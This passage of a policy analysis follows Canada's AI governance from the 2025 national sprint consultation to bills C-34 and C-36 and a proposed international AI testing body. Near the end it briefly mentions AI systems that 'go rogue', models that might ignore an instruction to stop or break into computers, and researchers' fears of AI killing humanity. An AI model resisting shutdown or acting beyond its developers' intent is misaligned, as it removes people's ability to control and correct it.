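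That month Solomon announced a "national sprint", a consultation on a new AI strategy that ran from 1 to 31 October. In June he had mocked the idea of consulting 5,000 people. The sprint drew responses from more than 11,300 people, the most his department had ever received, according to the *Summary of Inputs* (2026) published by ISED, the federal innovation department. He also appointed a task force of 28 people from industry, universities, think tanks and non-profits, who produced 32 reports.

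Critics disliked the questions as well as the deadline. One question asked how Canada could connect research with commercialisation "to meet strategic business needs". Blair Attard-Frost, who studies AI governance at the University of Alberta, told Lunau that non-experts would struggle to answer such technical questions in thirty days. She thought the consultation resembled a "checkbox exercise".

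On the last day of the sprint, civil society groups sent ministers an open letter rejecting it. The date comes from the French version, Amnistie internationale's *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l’Intelligence artificielle et de l’Innovation numérique* (2025). Forty-one organisations and more than 120 individuals signed, including the Centre for Free Expression, Amnesty International's Canadian sections, PEN Canada, YWCA Canada and Deibert.

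According to the letter's English text, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, Solomon intended to depart from "over-indexing" on harm prevention, which suggested "a troubling lack of understanding" of AI's harms. In the June press reports, his phrase was "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The letter puts only "over-indexing" in quotation marks, so it does not strictly misquote him, but most readers would assume he had complained of too much harm prevention. In fact, he had said the job of regulation was to prevent injuries and had promised privacy rules.

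The signatories had a point, because in June Solomon proposed nothing to replace AIDA's pre-release checks on AI systems. They could fairly have written that his plans would leave people less protected than AIDA would have. But their wording was unfair to him, and his complaint about too many warnings is poor evidence that he did not understand the harms.

The letter describes ten kinds of harm:

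- growing inequality and weaker labour rights, including software that monitors workers or sets their pay unfairly
- data centres' use of water and energy
- the taking of Indigenous peoples' knowledge and land
- racial bias in areas such as health care, housing, mortgages, immigration and policing
- pornographic deepfakes of women and girls
- inaccurate "gender recognition" and other systems that harm LGBTQ people
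- damage to mental health, including the suicides of teenagers after long exchanges with chatbots
- surveillance, leaks of private information and security flaws
- the exclusion of disabled people, which the letter connects to eugenic ideas among promoters of AI
- fabricated text, images and video

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Automated fraud detection in the Netherlands wrongly accused welfare recipients, and the letter cites a Dutch ruling that this violated human rights. The passage on eugenics is mostly an argument about the beliefs of people in the industry. The letter states that its signatories may not agree on every point.

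The list omits loss of control of advanced AI, the danger that most alarmed Hinton and Bengio. Fenwick McKelvey, a Concordia University professor who signed the letter, later said that "AI's real existential threat is to democracy itself" (quoted in *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*, published by the civil liberties coalition ICLMG in 2026).

Solomon's point about the United States and China hardly applies to most of this list, because Canadian law can apply to a landlord, employer or immigration office that uses a biased system. Governments can also do great damage with their own software. A commentary in The Breach on Carney's AI agenda cited Australia's "robodebt" scheme for recovering welfare payments, which led to A$1.8 billion in compensation for 443,000 people.

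The signatories demanded that the government extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey to remove its bias towards business. In the meantime they refused to take part in what they called "a facade for manufacturing consent". Deibert told Lunau that he did not want to "lend credibility to such flawed processes". He wanted mandatory transparency, independent audits of AI companies' platforms and stronger privacy law. Bengio had also requested much of this.

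The distrust went back to AIDA. The letter said the government had held "a similarly flawed consultation" on it. Andrew Clement, whose count showed that business had heavily dominated the meetings on Bill C-27, also signed the letter. His count does not measure how much influence each side had, but it helps explain why the signatories saw a short, business-minded consultation as a repeat of the earlier one.

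Lunau put the complaints to Solomon in October, while the sprint was under way. "The mix on the [task force] is pretty good," Solomon said. He asked whether the findings of a year-long task force would still be relevant when they arrived. The signatories had asked in their letter for only about three more months. The strategy ran late anyway and came out four months after the deadline they had proposed, so the extension would probably have done him little harm.

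### What the consultations produced

The signatories believed the government had already decided the outcome "behind closed doors". The published results only partly support that charge. Global News reported that respondents to the official survey raised many of the letter's concerns, including weak regulation, environmental damage and job losses.

In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the task force's reports with the government's summary and found that task force members were also divided over regulation. Some wanted to move quickly on regulation, while others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and put Canadian firms at a disadvantage. He thought the summary hid this dispute by presenting trust as a goal everyone shared. Geist had at first doubted the task force because it left out too many voices, but he thought its members had given candid advice.

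Some of that advice would have confirmed the signatories' fears. BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force* quotes one submission that urged the government to "aggressively tackle the negative public sentiment" on AI. The submission treated public concern as an obstacle to investment.

It is hard to tell how well the summary reflects the public's answers. ISED used four AI models to read the answers and had people check the results. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the summary contains little data and does not show how many people held a given view. ISED published the task force's reports in full but not the survey responses, so Geist could make his comparison only for the experts.

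The law professor Teresa Scassa pointed out in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that the official summary never mentions the controversy, so its readers would not know that dozens of organisations had boycotted the process. OpenMedia, an internet advocacy group, signed the letter but still took part, sending the government a submission based on 3,020 responses from its community.

The letter's organisers opened their alternative, the People's Consultation on AI, on 21 January 2026. They offered guides for people who knew little about AI and encouraged groups to hold local discussions. The consultation attracted 65 submissions, which the organisers sent to Carney, Solomon and the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, on 30 March, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). By then the open letter had 275 signatories, according to an email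 from the organisers that Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list.

Several submissions raised job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory human rights assessments of AI in the public sector, and openness about its use in immigration, policing and national security. Another group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI. The consultation received 65 submissions, mostly from people who chose to answer a protest, so it cannot show what Canadians in general think. It did record detailed proposals from groups that the sprint had missed.

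Some submissions mentioned the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account over violent activity but had not told the police. Hinton, a critic of the industry, had told senators that the company's choice was harder than it looked, because he guessed that thousands of other users had equally alarming profiles.

The government later allowed more time for at least one AI consultation. In July 2026, ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) gave the public two months to comment on AI transparency, including how to track serious incidents.

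## Did later government policy follow the remarks?

Later legislation mostly followed the remarks. By early December 2026 the government had proposed the privacy rules that Solomon promised in June 2025 and an online safety bill that covers chatbots, but no law on AI models themselves. None of the new rules was in force yet. The way Solomon talked about the most advanced AI changed more. In the autumn of 2026 he began to call the risk of AI "going rogue" a real concern, and to ask other countries for an international body that would test models before release.

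### The "sweet spot"

In December 2025 Solomon announced agreements on AI with Germany, Britain and the European Union at a meeting of G7 ministers in Montreal. He denied that working with pro-regulation Europe meant a change of course. "Our position is exactly where we have been," he told the Canadian Press, in an interview that paNOW carried. He said he had always looked for a "sweet spot" between the EU, which he thought had over-regulated, and the United States and China.

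That fits his more balanced remarks in June, but at that time he cited the two large powers' refusal to accept limits as a reason for Canada to hold back, whereas in December he presented them as an extreme for Canada to avoid. He also pointed out that American states were still trying to regulate AI, and days later President Trump signed an executive order to stop them.

Solomon's plans for legislation had changed little. He planned to bring back the privacy part of Bill C-27 without what he called its "much more all-encompassing attempt to regulate AI", in line with his decision not to revive AIDA. The new bill would also protect children and fight deepfakes, and he was considering age limits for chatbots.

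Heidi Tworek, who teaches history and public policy at the University of British Columbia, gave two reasons not to expect much regulation. She said the Trump administration's attitude made it harder to pass, and the Carney government seemed less interested because it was "much more concerned about the sort of innovation piece". She thought the make-up of the task force Solomon had appointed for the national sprint showed that the government was putting AI's commercial uses first.

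The budget only partly supported her reading. Carney's first budget, in the fall of 2025, included $925.6 million for computing infrastructure under Canadian control, but $800 million came from funds the government had already set aside. At that point, Solomon's promise to "invest billions" was not much further along than his promise of privacy rules.

### OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account months earlier but did not alert the police because it concluded that the activity did not meet its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious ...".

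Solomon summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to explain. According to Geist (2026), he was disappointed afterwards and said they had not presented "substantial new safety protocols". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would regulate AI companies if OpenAI did not make changes.

Solomon later told the House of Commons industry committee that he had spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said he had demanded that the company review its past cases with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, deal directly with Canadian police and bring in mental health experts. Four months after the shooting, the institute was still working on its assessment.

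Solomon could back these demands about how a foreign company handles dangerous users only with public pressure and the threat of a future law. His decision to drop AIDA was not the cause, because the act had a two-year lead time. Even if Parliament had passed it on the day the session ended in January 2025, companies would still have had no duties under it in February 2026.

Geist thought a duty to report users to the police was the wrong response and wanted an AI transparency act instead. People tell chatbots private things, and a company that risked punishment for missing a threat would have a reason to monitor everyone more closely. The government's previous online harms bill, which also died in January 2025, had exempted private communications and did not require companies to monitor users proactively. The government had added those protections after an earlier proposal drew heavy criticism.

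His warning about surveillance is persuasive, but transparency alone might not have changed the outcome. OpenAI could have published its threshold for calling the police and still decided that this account did not meet it.

### AI for All

The national strategy, AI for All, came out on 4 June 2026. Its first principle was trust, and it left regulation to two separate pieces of legislation on privacy and online safety. Geist (2026) wrote the same day that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation, and that Solomon's view that his predecessors had "over-indexed" on it "remains largely unchanged".

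Geist objected that the strategy put off the difficult decisions. He argued that Canada could never outspend the market on AI, so its main job was to create a legal framework in which people would invest in the technology and trust it. He was not asking for AIDA back. A day earlier, he had complained that the government's other digital policies were alarming technology giants and prompting Canadian companies to consider moving abroad.

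Solomon's appearance before the industry committee on 15 June supports Geist's judgement. Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois member, praised the strategy's support for business but said that on oversight "there is nothing". He asked whether Solomon intended to introduce an AI bill like AIDA, which was part 3 of Bill C-27. Solomon replied with the strategy's targets for jobs and adoption and did not mention such a bill. When Ste-Marie asked why the strategy ignored ethics in generative AI, part of the answer was that Canada already had a voluntary code.

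Ste-Marie also asked why the strategy did not mention an international treaty or harmonising rules with Europe. Solomon talked mostly about trade, citing a technology alliance with Germany and the merger of Cohere with a German AI company, Aleph Alpha. He also said that countries were coordinating on age limits for social media. He did not use the question to propose an international safety body, an idea he began promoting three months later.

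Solomon described the government as "team pragmatic", between a "team pompom" that opposed any regulation and a "team pitchfork" that wanted to stop AI altogether. This repeated his earlier argument about finding a sweet spot, but contrasted it with positions that were easier to argue against. Few of the critics who had responded to him wanted to stop AI, and many wanted audits.

### The two bills

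On 10 June 2026, a year to the day after Solomon's first speech, the government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34). Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*, reported that the bill would also create a new regulator. Five days later, Solomon tabled his own bill, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36).

Bill C-34 belongs to Marc Miller, the culture minister. It would place a duty of care, a legal obligation to guard against harm, on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes how this would work:

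1. The large social media services have to bar users under 16.
2. Each company draws up a plan to make its service safe for children.
3. The new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, reviews the plan.
4. If the commission approves it, the company no longer has to apply the age limit.

One weakness is that the ban could start before the commission is ready to review anything. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to delay the ban until the commission was ready. She also wanted the bill to list what a plan must cover, including addictive design and content recommendation systems.

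Bill C-36 would replace a privacy law about 25 years old. Solomon told the committee that it would treat children's information as sensitive and give people the right to have deepfakes of themselves deleted. It would also act against surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses what it knows about a customer to set that customer's price. Companies would have to be more open about automated decisions, such as those on mortgages and jobs.

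That last duty only partly overlaps with AIDA. An applicant turned down by a bank's software could learn more about how the decision was made, whereas AIDA's checks for bias would have come before the bank used the software, whether or not anyone complained.

Published figures for the penalties differ. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives a maximum of $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, while *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) gives $25 million or 5 percent. Both are probably right, because Bill C-27 set the lower maximum for administrative penalties and the higher one for serious offences, and C-36 seems to have kept them.

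### Who would enforce them, and when

The Digital Safety Commission would have five members and enforce both bills. The privacy commissioner, who answers to Parliament, now oversees private-sector privacy but cannot issue binding orders or heavy fines. In October 2025, the current commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked for stronger enforcement. Solomon's bill would create stronger powers but give them to the Digital Safety Commission.

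Geist called the creation of a new regulator the bill's biggest mistake. He had long shared the view that weak enforcement was the main problem with Canadian privacy law, and he welcomed the new rights and penalties. But the government would need years to set up the regulator, so he expected the law to take effect in 2030 or later, although it could otherwise have been ready in 2027. He also thought the regulator would have too much to do.

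The 2030 date is Geist's estimate, which Parliament Audit repeats, and the government could move faster. His argument is still strong because the privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, already has an office and staff. A combined regulator has some advantages, since the same chatbot might both endanger a child and leak the child's data, but the government could have given Dufresne the new powers in the meantime.

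OpenMedia's campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* objects to the commission's lack of independence. Cabinet would appoint its members, and it would report to the AI minister, who is also supposed to attract investment in AI. This is a reasonable worry about Solomon in particular, given how often he has said that rules must not stifle innovators.

Neither bill was law at the start of December 2026, though C-34 was further along. Griffin (2026), in *‘Waiting too long’*, reported on 23 October that MPs were about to debate it at second reading, when they vote on a bill's general principle. By early December, the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can largely decide which amendments succeed. C-36 was waiting for Parliament to return in September, and in November Solomon still called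 it legislation he had tabled.

Even if the privacy bill and C-34 both pass unchanged, Canada will not have a law on AI models. The privacy bill controls what companies do with personal information, and C-34 deals with the safety of people, mainly children, who use a service. A law on models would require developers to test them before release, for example to see whether a model can break into computer systems or will ignore an instruction to stop. A company could handle data properly and run a chatbot that is safe for children without doing those tests.

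Canada relied on AI companies to cooperate on their most powerful models. No Canadian law required Anthropic, for example, to give the country access to its Mythos model. When Conservative MP Raquel Dancho pressed Solomon in June about AI-enabled cyberattacks, he said Canada had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had created for selected governments and organisations.

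### The change of emphasis in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

Reporters asked Solomon about it the next day. He said that such warnings were not new, that there were "real concerns" about AI, and that both regulatory and technical solutions existed, according to *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026), a Canadian Press story. His regulatory example was the privacy bill and its new regulator. That was a poor answer to Coxon, who feared companies racing to build AI that improves itself, because a right to delete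 one's data does nothing to address that race. Solomon's other example, Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI, was more relevant.

A week later he told ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal, that Canada was setting up "a regulator with teeth" that could hold large technology companies to account "with billions of dollars in fines". BetaKit, which reported the speech, put the maximum penalty at $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue. At that rate, only companies with revenue above about $33 billion could be fined $1 billion, which includes Google and Meta but not most AI start-ups. The fines would also be for privacy and online safety violations. Solomon's tone had changed a great deal since "light, tight, right", but he was describing the regulator proposed in the June bills.

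The government's new idea that autumn was an international body. In mid-September Carney said the world could use a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate. Solomon raised the idea with G20 countries on 18 September and with the G7 four days later. He said the body would evaluate AI models before their release, as reported in The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

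This was a departure from June 2025, when Solomon had dismissed international constraints on AI as a failure. He now wanted an international check on AI models, which was much closer to Bengio's call for Canada to work with its allies. He had always opposed acting alone, so he could still claim to be consistent on that point.

Solomon was less sure of himself when a reporter asked whether Canada was leading the effort. *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes him as saying Canada was "advocating alongside our partners". He then turned to domestic chatbot rules and the funding for Bengio.

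Solomon made his clearest statement on advanced AI in Vancouver on 10 November, when a reporter asked about safeguards. Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, quotes him calling the alignment problem "a real concern". This is the difficulty of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. When alignment fails, the system, in Solomon's words, "goes rogue and does something else". In June 2025 he had said the aim was "not to scare people".

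He mentioned another $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, and $150 million for Bengio's attempt to build an AI designed so that it cannot go rogue. The $50 million doubles the institute's budget, though Dancho had calculated in June that it was only about 2 percent of the $2.3 billion in the national strategy. Canada's share of the $150 million is unclear, because the Canadian Press described the sum in September as Canada's investment, while Jäger attributes it to Canada and Germany together.

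Carney took the issue to the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the following week. He met China's president, Xi Jinping, on 17 November and the next day called for governments to coordinate their oversight of AI. According to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), the two leaders agreed to strengthen cooperation in the Canadian account of the meeting, which gave no mechanism or timetable. China was more willing to discuss the subject than Solomon's 2025 remarks had suggested, but it had not yet accepted any limits, and he had doubted that it would.

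On 3 December Solomon told reporters at a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that the board was urgent and that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). But the Financial Stability Board is a weak model for anyone who wants binding rules, because it has no legal power over banks and its members carry out its recommendations through their own laws. A similar technology board could recommend that developers test their models before release, but Canada would still need a law to make them do it.

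### Which steps bind companies

Some Canadian law already applied to AI. Solomon pointed out in Vancouver that nobody can develop an AI medical device and "just release it", because it needs approval first. He was right that critics exaggerate when they say there is no regulation. The steps he took or promoted as minister had much less legal force:

| Step | Type | Effect on companies by early December 2026 |
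|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34 (online safety) | Proposed law | None yet; would bind large social media platforms and major chatbots |
| Bill C-36 (privacy) | Proposed law | None yet; would bind businesses that handle personal information |
| Principles for building data centres, September 2026 | Voluntary | Companies choose whether to follow them |
| Money for the AI Safety Institute and Bengio's project | Funding | No duties |
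| Technology Stability Board | Diplomacy | No duties; countries had not agreed to create it |

The government came closest to a rule on AI models with its July 2026 consultation on AI transparency. When Solomon listed Canada's domestic safeguards in November, he mentioned the safety institute's work on incident reporting but no law that would require companies to report.
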